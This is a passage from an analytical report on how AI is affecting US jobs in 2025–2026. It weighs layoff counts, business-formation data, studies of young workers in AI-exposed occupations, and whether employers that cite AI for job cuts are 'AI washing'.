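Economist Michael Normyle said in an interview published by Interactive Brokers that almost all growth in applications since the start of 2025 had come from one-person businesses. He was referring to applications outside the high-propensity group. The bureau doesn't record how many people run these businesses, so some could have several owners or hire later. Still, the 2026 data support his main point, since high-propensity applications accounted for only 11% of the increase from February to June.

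Applicants have also become less likely to say they will pay wages. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) reported 40,386 applications with planned wages in August 2025. That was 18% more than in October 2026, even though total applications were lower in August 2025. According to *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses*, a summary of a Fortune story, applications with plans to hire were already down 4.4% in January from a year earlier. AI replacing founders' first employees could explain the decline, but so could more people registering side businesses that never needed employees.

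The projected number of new employer businesses rose for part of the year. International Business Times reported in July that the bureau expected about 29,700 a month, 17% above its estimates for 2025. The projection can rise while planned wages fall because the bureau also considers other characteristics, such as industry. The projection will be too high if AI has made new consulting firms less likely to need staff than earlier ones were.

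The payroll company Gusto found that 71% of Gen Z founders who started businesses in 2025 used AI in the process, compared with 42% of baby boomers, according to International Business Times' *More Gen Zs are Ditching Entry-Level Jobs to Start Businesses* (2026). These figures don't show how many would have started a business without AI. Gen Z founders accounted for only 9% of new businesses in Gusto's report, so their use of AI can explain only a small part of the total.

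AI may also help people start businesses that do need employees. Ember describes Cassidy Winkler, a flight attendant in Wisconsin who used ChatGPT and other chatbots while planning a Pilates studio. She had the idea during a slow season at work, not after a layoff, and now has three studios and 65 employees.

### Insecure workers and second incomes

People who still have jobs may register a business in case they lose them. In October 2026, unemployment was only 4.1%, but the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment had fallen to 48.0 from 53.6 a year earlier. Duprey argues that this combination is consistent with workers feeling insecure and building a backup income.

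Sarah Kunst, managing director of the investment firm Cleo Capital, gave a similar explanation for a rise in applications to start retail businesses in late 2025. In Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025), she said people were hearing about AI taking jobs while also facing layoffs, tariffs and stagnant wages. She said some wanted "a little bit of safe harbor", and online services had made it easy to set up a business.

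AI-attributed cuts could most plausibly have a larger effect on applications by worrying people who keep their jobs. A single announcement can worry thousands of them, so it could prompt more applications than the number of jobs cut. Comparing the 120,136 cuts with the rise in applications limits only the direct effect on people who were laid off. But fear of AI would be hard to separate from fear of a recession or higher prices, and consumer sentiment surveys don't ask people why they applied for a tax number.

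The kinds of businesses people register fit this explanation fairly well. Online shops are easy to run in the evening and rarely need employees. After a spike in applications from corporations planning internet sales, the Census Bureau found that few such businesses had gone on to hire employees in the past. It removed these applications from the high-propensity group in early 2026.

The share of 18- to 34-year-olds with a business or side project also rose, from 19% in 2021 to about 23% in 2025, according to Babson College research cited by International Business Times. Job insecurity could explain the increase, but so could a wish for independence. In a survey by the accounting-software maker Intuit QuickBooks, 43% of Gen Z respondents were considering starting a business in 2026, but the survey doesn't show how many will file an application.

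A person can have several of these motives at once. *From employees to entrepreneurs* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) describes Keiontae Bell, who left corporate banking to start a mobile tailoring business at a time of concern about AI and the economy. A banker who resigns to do this adds one business application but is not included in the Challenger count of job cuts, even if worry about AI prompted the decision.

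## What employment data and studies show about AI and jobs

US employment data through November 2026 show no mass replacement of workers by AI. But employment of young people in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI can do or speed up much of the work, has fallen well behind that of other young workers. This is mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people into these occupations, which a count of announced job cuts would miss.

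### AI-attributed cuts compared with all layoffs

US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the official survey of hiring and departures. The bureau reported 1.8 million in both May and June. The figure was 1.6 million again in September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026).

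Employers attributed 120,136 job cuts to AI from January to September, an average of about 13,300 a month, or 0.8% of the 1.6 million monthly layoffs and discharges. Even the 38,579 cuts in May equaled about 2% of that month's total. Some of these cuts were not actual US layoffs, so the share of laid-off Americans whose employers had publicly blamed AI was probably lower.

The official survey is too coarse to detect the job cuts attributed to AI. The bureau rounds its headline figure to the nearest 100,000, which is more than twice the number of AI-attributed cuts in any month of 2026. Layoffs and discharges also rose by about 200,000 between January and June, more than all the AI-attributed cuts from January through November.

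The 142,393 AI-attributed cuts through November equal about 0.09% of the roughly 159.2 million jobs on US payrolls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) explains that a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, which is more than nine times the average month's AI-attributed cuts. The national total therefore can't confirm that AI eliminated these jobs or rule out that it eliminated several times as many.

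### The labor market in late 2026

Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Revisions also lowered the estimates for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Early estimates change a lot. The bureau first reported 29,000 new jobs for September, raised that to 60,000 a month later, and has now lowered it again.

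Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) points out that the rate fell because the labor force, which includes only people who are working or looking for work, shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Someone who stops looking for a job lowers the rate just as someone who finds one does. Low unemployment is therefore weaker evidence against job losses from AI than it would be if the labor force were growing.

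Economists disagree about what the November figures mean. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong" and argued that employers had stopped adding jobs because few people were left to hire. If he is right, the weak payroll figures have little to do with AI. But a shortage of workers usually pushes up pay, and hourly wages rose only 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices.

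Layoffs remained rare in October. Employers laid off or discharged 1% of their workers, close to the lowest rate on record, and hired at a rate of 3.4%, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Openings rose to 4.6% of jobs, the highest rate since May 2024. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more openings than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more, although AI seems able to do much of the work in both. But an opening is only an intention to hire, and hires across the economy stayed at 5.4 million in October, according to *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (Newsroom America, 2026).

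### Software, finance and insurance

Declines in the industries where employers cite AI most may not be visible in national totals. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in November, so its October 2026 column does not include the latest revisions.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
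| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Commercial banking | 1,372,300 | 1,346,200 | −1.9% |
| Insurance | 3,007,500 | 2,917,800 | −3.0% |
| Securities and investments | 1,147,700 | 1,176,800 | +2.5% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
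| All nonfarm industries | 158,408,000 | 159,293,000 | +0.6% |

The three industries that include most software companies lost 75,000 jobs, or 2%. Finance and insurance together lost 97,000, nearly all in insurance. But employment grew in consulting, law and securities, where the work also consists largely of reading, writing and analysis. If AI exposure alone determined employment, these three should have shrunk too.

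Reports on AI and jobs often use the broader information industry as a stand-in for technology. That industry lost 119,000 jobs, or 4.2%, over the year to October. The decline is too large to be a sampling error, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the loss for the 12 months to September at 120,000, three times the threshold for statistical significance. But nearly three-fifths of the decline to October came from telecommunications, film and broadcasting, which have problems of their own.

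Job-cut announcements may capture only a small part of an industry's decline in employment. Insurers announced about 8,200 job cuts for all reasons from January through October, while employment in the industry fell by 89,700 over the 12 months to October. Most of the decline must have come from unannounced cuts or from departing workers whom insurers didn't replace. The figures do not show how much of the decline was due to AI.

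Before seasonal adjustment, the unemployment rate in October was 2.3% among people who last worked in financial activities, compared with 6.4% in information and 3.9% overall. The low rate in financial activities, where employment is shrinking, is more consistent with workers retiring and moving to other jobs than with mass layoffs.

### Why slower hiring escapes every layoff count

A company can shrink without laying anyone off or announcing anything if it hires fewer people than leave. Layoff counts don't include the people it would otherwise have hired, who don't know they missed out on a job.

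A small drop in hiring can outweigh a large number of announced job cuts. US employers hire about 5.4 million people a month. If AI reduced that by 1%, they would hire about 650,000 fewer people in a year, more than four times the job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January through November. That is 54,000 fewer hires a month, which would be hard to see in a figure that the Bureau of Labor Statistics rounds to the nearest 100,000.

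Slower hiring mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job, especially those leaving school or college. But it has causes other than AI. The share of workers who quit fell to 2.1% in October, and when fewer people leave, employers have fewer jobs to fill. To isolate AI's effect, researchers have to compare workers in occupations that are more and less exposed to it, because a generally weak job market should affect both groups alike.

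### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month. The economists sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure and track employment in each group by age.

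Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement overall. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They note that this agrees with earlier studies, including one from 2025 by Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center. The 2025 study predates the 2026 cuts.

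Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and partly because more young people left or lost their jobs. Challenger counts announced job cuts, so it could not have counted most of the gap.

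Earlier versions of the study put the gap at 13% for July 2025 and 16% for September 2025, but those figures are not directly comparable with the 19%. They came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, while the 19% is a simple comparison. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in 11 months.

#### Interest rates, overhiring and education

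Other events around the time ChatGPT came out could also have reduced employment among young programmers, and their effect could be mistaken for that of AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to expand, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether higher interest rates or pandemic overhiring explained the gap. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to higher interest rates. It also kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others by November 2022. A correction for overhiring should have stopped about there, but their relative position then fell below that level.

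These checks make it unlikely that interest rates or overhiring explain the whole gap. Education may explain part of it, because the gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of schooling. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed occupations employ many graduates. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

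The kinds of jobs that declined give the second explanation some support. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, meaning written rules and methods, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. For example, a new claims handler at an insurer mostly applies the policy manual, which software can also do, but a handler with 20 years' experience may notice that a claim looks wrong before knowing why.

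Employment also declined mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it more to help with their own work. Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom would not obviously produce that pattern. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, but it is a correlation, and the economists call their results descriptive, not causal.

#### How to measure exposure

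The result could also depend on how the researchers decide which occupations are exposed to AI. Their main measure comes from a study that used the AI model GPT-4 to rate the extent to which language models could do each of an occupation's tasks. It captures what AI might do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Because the ratings rely on a model from 2023, they may also understate exposure in jobs that AI has only recently become able to do.

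The other measure is the Anthropic Economic Index, which records the tasks people bring to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The distinction between automating and assisting comes from this index. But the index covers only one company's product, and the release used for the study's main results includes only Claude's consumer app. It would not include an insurer's use of claims software built on Claude. Later releases include that kind of use, and the economists also report results for them.

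The gap also appears under several other measures of AI exposure, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one rating system. But differences in education could still explain it, because most of these measures rank office jobs for graduates near the top.

#### Whose payrolls are in the sample

Compared with American employers overall, the ADP sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and workers in AI-exposed occupations, and too few restaurants and shops. It also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, although the gap remains when the researchers include them. Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers, and the researchers fill in some of them from those workers' other records.

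The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version. They also report that, with improved data, estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction but depend more on model details. That is a weakness because this adjustment is the most direct check on whether exposed young workers happened to work for shrinking companies. However, government records analyzed at the Census Bureau show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

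So the decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI is probably real, but 19% may be too high for the country as a whole, and how much of it AI caused is unknown.

### Graduates' unemployment in summer 2026

If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, unemployment among new graduates might be expected to jump. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a jump in the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when graduates' unemployment is usually highest.

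Researchers compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If unemployment rose from 6% to 7% among recent graduates and from 2% to 3% among older ones, both rates would be up one point, so the problem would be affecting graduates in general. If it rose by two points for recent graduates and one point for older ones, the extra point could be due to AI.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and no statistically significant rise relative to either comparison group. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

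The household survey covers about 60,000 households, and only a small fraction of them include a recent graduate. A real but moderate rise in their unemployment could therefore be statistically insignificant. AI may also affect the comparison groups. If it hurt older graduates just as much, comparing them with recent graduates would show no effect.

These findings contradict the Stanford study less than they seem to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but manages a shop instead is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate. In the ADP records, she would be missing from the exposed occupations and might appear in the less exposed ones, where young people's employment grew. She may still earn less and have less chance to learn programming.

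Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. These are often the same office jobs that AI can affect, but employers might also be moving them abroad or preferring experienced people who need less supervision. The Stanford gap persisted after the researchers accounted for remote work, so remote work can't easily explain it, but the overlap shows how hard it is to separate the effect of AI from other changes in office work.

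### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Employers that need less labor from a worker can hold down pay instead of cutting jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found signs of this across 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed to AI if it scored at least 0.5 on the Anthropic Economic Index, then compared changes in pay and employment in high- and low-exposure occupations after 2023.

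The researchers detected no effect on employment, but they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the highly exposed occupations. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. They estimate that 5.8 million workers are losing a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

The pattern across pay levels is a reason to doubt that AI caused the slowdown in wage growth. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and those raises were bound to slow down. If service jobs exposed to AI had benefited more than others, this slowdown would look like an effect of AI. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their data end before the 2026 surge in job cuts attributed to AI.

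Edlich and Slok's result also conflicts with the Stanford study, which found that employers had adjusted employment and not base pay. Part of the disagreement could arise because Edlich and Slok look at whole occupations, where a fall in the number of 22-year-olds may barely change total employment. But that doesn't explain the difference on pay, because hiring fewer low-paid beginners should raise an occupation's average pay. Until other researchers reproduce the wage effect, it is weaker evidence than the gap in young workers' employment.

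### What executives and workers report

Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reported on a survey of executives published as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. More than 90% said AI had had no impact on employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected labor productivity.

The two answers are consistent, because a company can't easily do the same work with fewer people if AI has not increased how much each employee gets done. This counts against the idea that AI is already replacing workers at most firms.

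But most firms can report no effect from AI even if it has eliminated many jobs, because large firms employ far more people than small ones. For example, if nine companies with 100 employees each report no effect and a tenth with 10,000 employees has cut 5% of its staff because of AI, then 90% of the companies report no effect, yet AI has eliminated 500 of their combined 10,900 jobs, or 4.6%. This matters because large companies account for most of the AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count. Executives also have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI, and the three-year period includes a time when the tools were much less useful.

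The New York Fed's August survey of firms in its region asked more precisely about layoffs and hiring. TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended* gives the results for service firms that use AI:

- 4% had laid off workers because of AI in the past six months
- 15% were hiring fewer people than they otherwise would have, up from 12% in 2025
- 13% had hired more people because of AI

No manufacturer reported AI-related layoffs in 2025 or 2026. Nearly four times as many service firms had slowed hiring as had laid people off, which agrees with the Stanford finding about how employers adjust. But almost as many service firms had hired extra people as had slowed hiring. The percentages count firms, so they don't show whether more jobs were gained or lost.

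TechRadar's headline overstated the survey's findings. A regional survey in August could not show that AI layoffs had ended nationwide, and employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November.

Workers give a higher estimate than employers do. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Roughly 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance.

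About 163 million Americans have jobs, so the 3% that many people found reassuring would be nearly five million people. Challenger attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI from 2023 through November 2026, less than a twentieth as many.

The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many employers cut jobs because of AI without saying so, or many workers wrongly blame AI. Both probably happen. Laid-off employees seldom know why managers chose their jobs, and news coverage makes AI easy to blame. Only about 38 people in the survey said yes, so sampling error alone could put the true share between about 2% and 4%. The survey is useful evidence that the Challenger count may be missing cuts, but five million is not a credible estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

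### Small firms that adopt AI and grow

The payroll company Gusto found that very small firms that adopted AI hired faster than similar firms that knew about AI but had not adopted it. The study covered 2,262 Gusto customers, according to International Business Times' *Small Businesses Using AI Are Hiring More, Not Less* (2026). Adopters' headcount grew relative to that of the other firms, and the difference rose gradually from about 4.5% to 6.8% by the end of the fourth quarter.

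The effect came from firms with fewer than 10 employees, which grew about 10% more than comparable firms without AI. At that rate, ten companies with five employees each would hire about five extra people in total. Firms with 10 or more employees showed no significant difference.

AI could help a tiny firm grow by freeing its owner's time. If the owner of a repair shop spends a day a week on invoices and advertising, software that does most of this gives her more time for repairs. Once she has more customers than she can serve, she hires someone. A bank already has departments for invoices and advertising, so the same software might let it employ fewer people there.

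Growth could also lead firms to adopt AI. An owner with plenty of orders has more reason to try new tools and more money to pay for them, and she would have hired people anyway. Comparing adopters only with firms that had heard of AI reduces this problem by leaving out owners who pay no attention to new technology, but it doesn't account for differences in whether owners expect to grow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider comparing adopters with other firms a promising way to measure AI's effects, but they warn of this problem.

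Gusto's finding is therefore weak evidence that AI causes hiring, but it is a reason not to assume that every firm using AI will shrink. It applies to firms with fewer than 10 employees, so large companies could still be cutting jobs. The ADP sample used in the Stanford study includes few firms that small.

### How group losses fit with stable totals

A steep decline in a small group can be hard to see in the national total. Suppose an economy had 1,000 workers in November 2022, including 50 young people in exposed occupations. An 11% decline in that group would be a loss of five or six jobs. If total employment rose by 6% over the same period, as it did in the ADP sample, the economy would still gain 60 jobs overall.

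In the national total, job gains in some industries also offset losses in others. From October 2025 to October 2026, information, finance and insurance, and computer systems design lost about 242,000 jobs combined, while health care gained 377,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This does not mean that workers from the shrinking industries moved into health care, since an insurance analyst, for example, would need years of training to become a nurse.

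AI also creates some jobs. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. In construction, contractors who do specialized work on nonresidential buildings, such as wiring and cooling, employed about 101,000 more people in October 2026 than a year earlier, while those working on homes employed about 36,000 fewer. Data centers need a lot of wiring and cooling, so they are a likely reason for the difference. However, many of these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

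Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that some people describe AI as replacing workers "en masse" but that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The official figures and most of the studies support her. Her statement about mass replacement is also consistent with the losses among young workers, which are too small to change the national total and involve few layoffs.

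### Evidence that is older than the technology

AI has improved faster than researchers can collect and analyze employment data. Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025, the Stanford records in June 2026, and Fairlie and Wu's survey in August. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering tests in which AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The systems have become far more capable since then, so a study of AI's average effect on jobs since 2022 mostly measures what employers did with weaker tools.

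Employers also take time to respond, because a company has to buy a system, test it and reorganize work around it before it knows how many people it needs. The lack of mass displacement through mid-2026 is therefore good evidence about the tools companies were using by then, but much weaker evidence about what they will do with tools released since.

This doesn't mean large job losses are coming. The same lag would hide new jobs as well as lost ones, and cheaper work can increase demand for it. If AI halves the cost of a piece of software, customers may order more than twice as much, which would give developers more work.

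The Stanford team now updates its main results every month, which should make any new effects visible sooner. If AI begins to replace experienced workers, the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations should appear among people in their 30s and 40s too, but it had not done so by June 2026.

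## What employers mean when they name AI as the reason

Few of the employers that cited AI in 2026 claimed that it was already doing the work of the people losing their jobs. Most expected it to do that work later, or cited it alongside other reasons. They may have been sincere, so the lack of a working replacement does not by itself show AI washing.

### What the companies claimed

The table compares the main company cases, including one from 2025 at the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped reduce support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

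| Company | AI already does the work | The company expects AI to do it | The cuts pay for AI | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Yes, in customer support | Not stated | Not stated | AI only "helped" |
| Block | Partly, in software engineering | Yes | Not stated | Fewer managers, fewer projects |
| Barclays | Partly, among developers | Yes, as it updates its systems | Possibly, since it will invest some of the savings | Systems overhaul, branch staffing |
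| Visa | Unclear | Yes | Possibly, since it wanted money for growth | Efficiency |
| American Express | No sign of it in the jobs being cut | Yes, after reorganizing | Not stated | Fewer layers of management |
| Procter & Gamble | Partly, alongside robots and older automation | Yes, by 2030 | Not stated | Supply-chain costs |
| Allstate | It answers calls, but the link to the cuts is unclear | Unclear | Not stated | AI was only "a factor" |
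| Standard Chartered | Unclear | Yes, by 2030 | Not stated | Other automation |
| Meta's Reality Labs | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably, by Challenger's account | A change in priorities |

Only Salesforce has an unqualified yes in the first column. Wharton professor Peter Cappelli advises reading past the headlines of such announcements, because employers often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said, as quoted in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His description fits American Express and Standard Chartered well, but it is less fair to Block and Barclays, which could point to developers who already got more done with AI.

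Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 claims handlers. If AI software already reads the claim forms, AI has replaced them. If the insurer plans to install the software next year, or needs the handlers' salaries to pay for it, AI has not replaced anyone yet. AI is still the reason for the cuts, so citing it is not AI washing.

Researchers sometimes miss these differences too. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists early-2026 cuts at Oracle, Amazon, Dell, Block and Meta and says almost all of these companies cited AI-related restructuring as the primary reason. But Amazon did not explicitly mention AI when it announced its cuts.

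### Cutting jobs before the technology is ready

Finance executives at large companies expected AI to reduce employment far more in 2026 than it had in 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance executives near the end of 2025, mostly through a regular survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives chose from ranges, such as a decrease of 1% to 5%, to report how much AI had changed their company's total employment that year and how much they expected it to change the next. Companies with at least 500 workers reported an average decline of 0.01% for 2025 and expected one of 0.7% for 2026.

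The executives also perceived larger productivity gains than their companies' revenue and employment implied. The researchers think some of the revenue may arrive later. John Graham, one of the researchers, described the gains as more of a wish than a realized fact, according to Fortune (2026).

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives worldwide at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, but that the reductions did not correlate with higher returns on investment. If AI had taken over the work at most of these companies, the savings on salaries should have raised returns, unless the AI cost nearly as much as the employees it replaced.

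In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to bring at least some reduction in headcount within two years. Only 32% of executives thought their organizations combined people and AI effectively, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. The survey's nearly 12,000 respondents included employees and investors, so the number of chief executives was much smaller. The 99% would also include chief executives who expected a reduction of only one job.

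In a 2025 survey by the research firm Forrester, reported in *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI was not a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect their operations. Forrester sees a contradiction in these answers, but slowing hiring is a sensible response to uncertainty because it is easier to reverse than layoffs.

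In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and the company stopped hiring. In May 2025 it began recruiting again so that customers could always speak to a person.

Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Some of the companies started laying people off to free up capital for AI before they invested heavily in it (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*).

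### Why an employer might name AI

Blaming AI for layoffs sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales or past overhiring. In January 2026 the research firm Oxford Economics wrote that it suspected some companies of presenting layoffs as good news in this way, Lichtenberg reported. The firm did not identify any such companies.

Employers may also have a political motive for naming AI, since blaming tariffs would mean criticizing the government. Allwork.Space's *Yale Report* (2026) describes AI as a convenient scapegoat for layoffs that stem from government policy and economic strain.

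Investors, however, don't reliably reward companies for citing AI. Clifford (2025) reports in *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* that Goldman Sachs analysts compared layoff announcements with earnings reports and share prices, and found that shares fell by an average of 2% when companies gave benign reasons such as automation. Companies that had announced layoffs also had slower profit growth than others in their industries, and faster growth in debt, interest costs and capital spending. The analysts thought that some were really cutting costs to offset higher interest payments and falling profitability. But a company cutting staff to pay for AI could also have rising debt and capital spending, and AI would then be a true reason for the cuts.

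Ma and his colleagues found that the average share-price reaction to AI-linked layoffs was close to zero, with Block among the exceptions. Of the 23 companies in a CNBC tally that had tied layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, according to Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). That is close to half, as chance would predict, and the prices also reflect everything else that had happened to those companies since the announcements.

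Naming AI could still help a company whose shares fall, by making the fall smaller. For example, a company with dropping sales might see its shares lose 2% if it cites AI, but 6% if it admits that sales are dropping. Measuring that benefit would require comparing similar companies that made similar cuts but gave different reasons. Managers also act on what they believe investors want, and the jump in Block's shares in February was easier to notice than an average share-price change near zero.

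### Why an employer might avoid naming it

Axios reported that in an August 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 US adults, 61% believed AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, while 21% expected more. Andy Challenger told Axios that working hard to replace employees with software could "taint a company".

By August, several companies were denying that AI had replaced anyone while acknowledging its influence. Etsy, an online marketplace, said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", although AI was changing the skills the company needed. Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers, said much the same about cutting 20% of its staff. Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles the company had eliminated in July.

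Such wording can change the Challenger count considerably. If Microsoft had cited AI instead, and all 4,800 jobs were in the US, July's AI total could have been 44% higher. AI-attributed cuts fell by more than two-thirds in August, so more careful wording may explain part of the low autumn counts. But Procter & Gamble and Allstate cited AI in November, so not every large employer had become cautious.

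Citing AI can also make the remaining staff less willing to use it. Ma's team analyzed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, and found that attitudes toward AI worsened sharply after companies announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees viewed AI more favorably tended to be more productive, but working for a successful company could itself make people more optimistic about AI.

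Technology companies that need local permission to build data centers also take a political risk if they boast about replacing workers with AI. Opposition to AI grew during the 2026 midterm elections, partly because of fears about jobs, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against development, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Voters also objected to the centers' use of electricity and water.

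The law discourages employers from falsely naming AI as the reason for layoffs. David Shargel, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators thought they had misled investors about layoffs. He added that employees tend to know how much AI their employer uses, so they can often spot an invented explanation (Bracewell, 2026).

These pressures may lead a company to give different explanations for the same job cuts. Amazon gave AI as one reason for its October 2025 cuts, but chief executive Andy Jassy later said AI was not really behind them, according to the software vendor SoftwareSeni.

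### What managers admit

The most direct evidence of AI washing comes from a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. HR Dive reported that 59% said their companies framed layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven "because it plays better with stakeholders" than giving financial constraints as the real reason. Resume.org, the career site that released the results, benefits from the publicity such surveys bring.

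The 59% combines the 17% who said their companies did exactly this and the 42% who said their companies did it somewhat. A manager might choose "somewhat" if AI was a real but minor reason that the company overemphasized. The question also covered hiring slowdowns, which are not job cuts, and the people who hire staff often don't write the announcements for investors. The survey makes it likely that AI washing is common, but it does not show that 59% of AI-attributed cuts had another cause.

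In the same survey, 44% cited AI as a driver of layoffs, but only 9% said it had fully replaced certain roles. Some of that gap may be AI washing. The rest could come from employers that had automated only part of a job or were cutting jobs in expectation of future AI.

Employers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In another Resume.org poll, 51% of business leaders said their company had laid off workers, or planned to, specifically because AI was consolidating or eliminating roles. An employer that merges two jobs into one after buying new software could answer yes and still deny that AI had fully replaced anyone.

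In 2025, Goldman Sachs surveyed its own investment bankers about their clients. The bankers said that 11% of the companies, and 31% of those in technology, media and communications, were cutting jobs because of AI, according to Fortune (2025). Bankers have less reason than a company's managers to make its layoffs sound good, but they may only have repeated what their clients told them.

### What economists and AI executives say

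Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers (Fortune, 2026). He did not know how many layoffs were of each kind.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the link between AI and layoffs "too lazy" in many cases, TechRadar reported, and asked how companies could have been laying people off because of AI two years ago if it had become useful only six months ago. *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs* (Shibu, 2026), published in late May, reported that he also said some executives cited AI to "sound smart".

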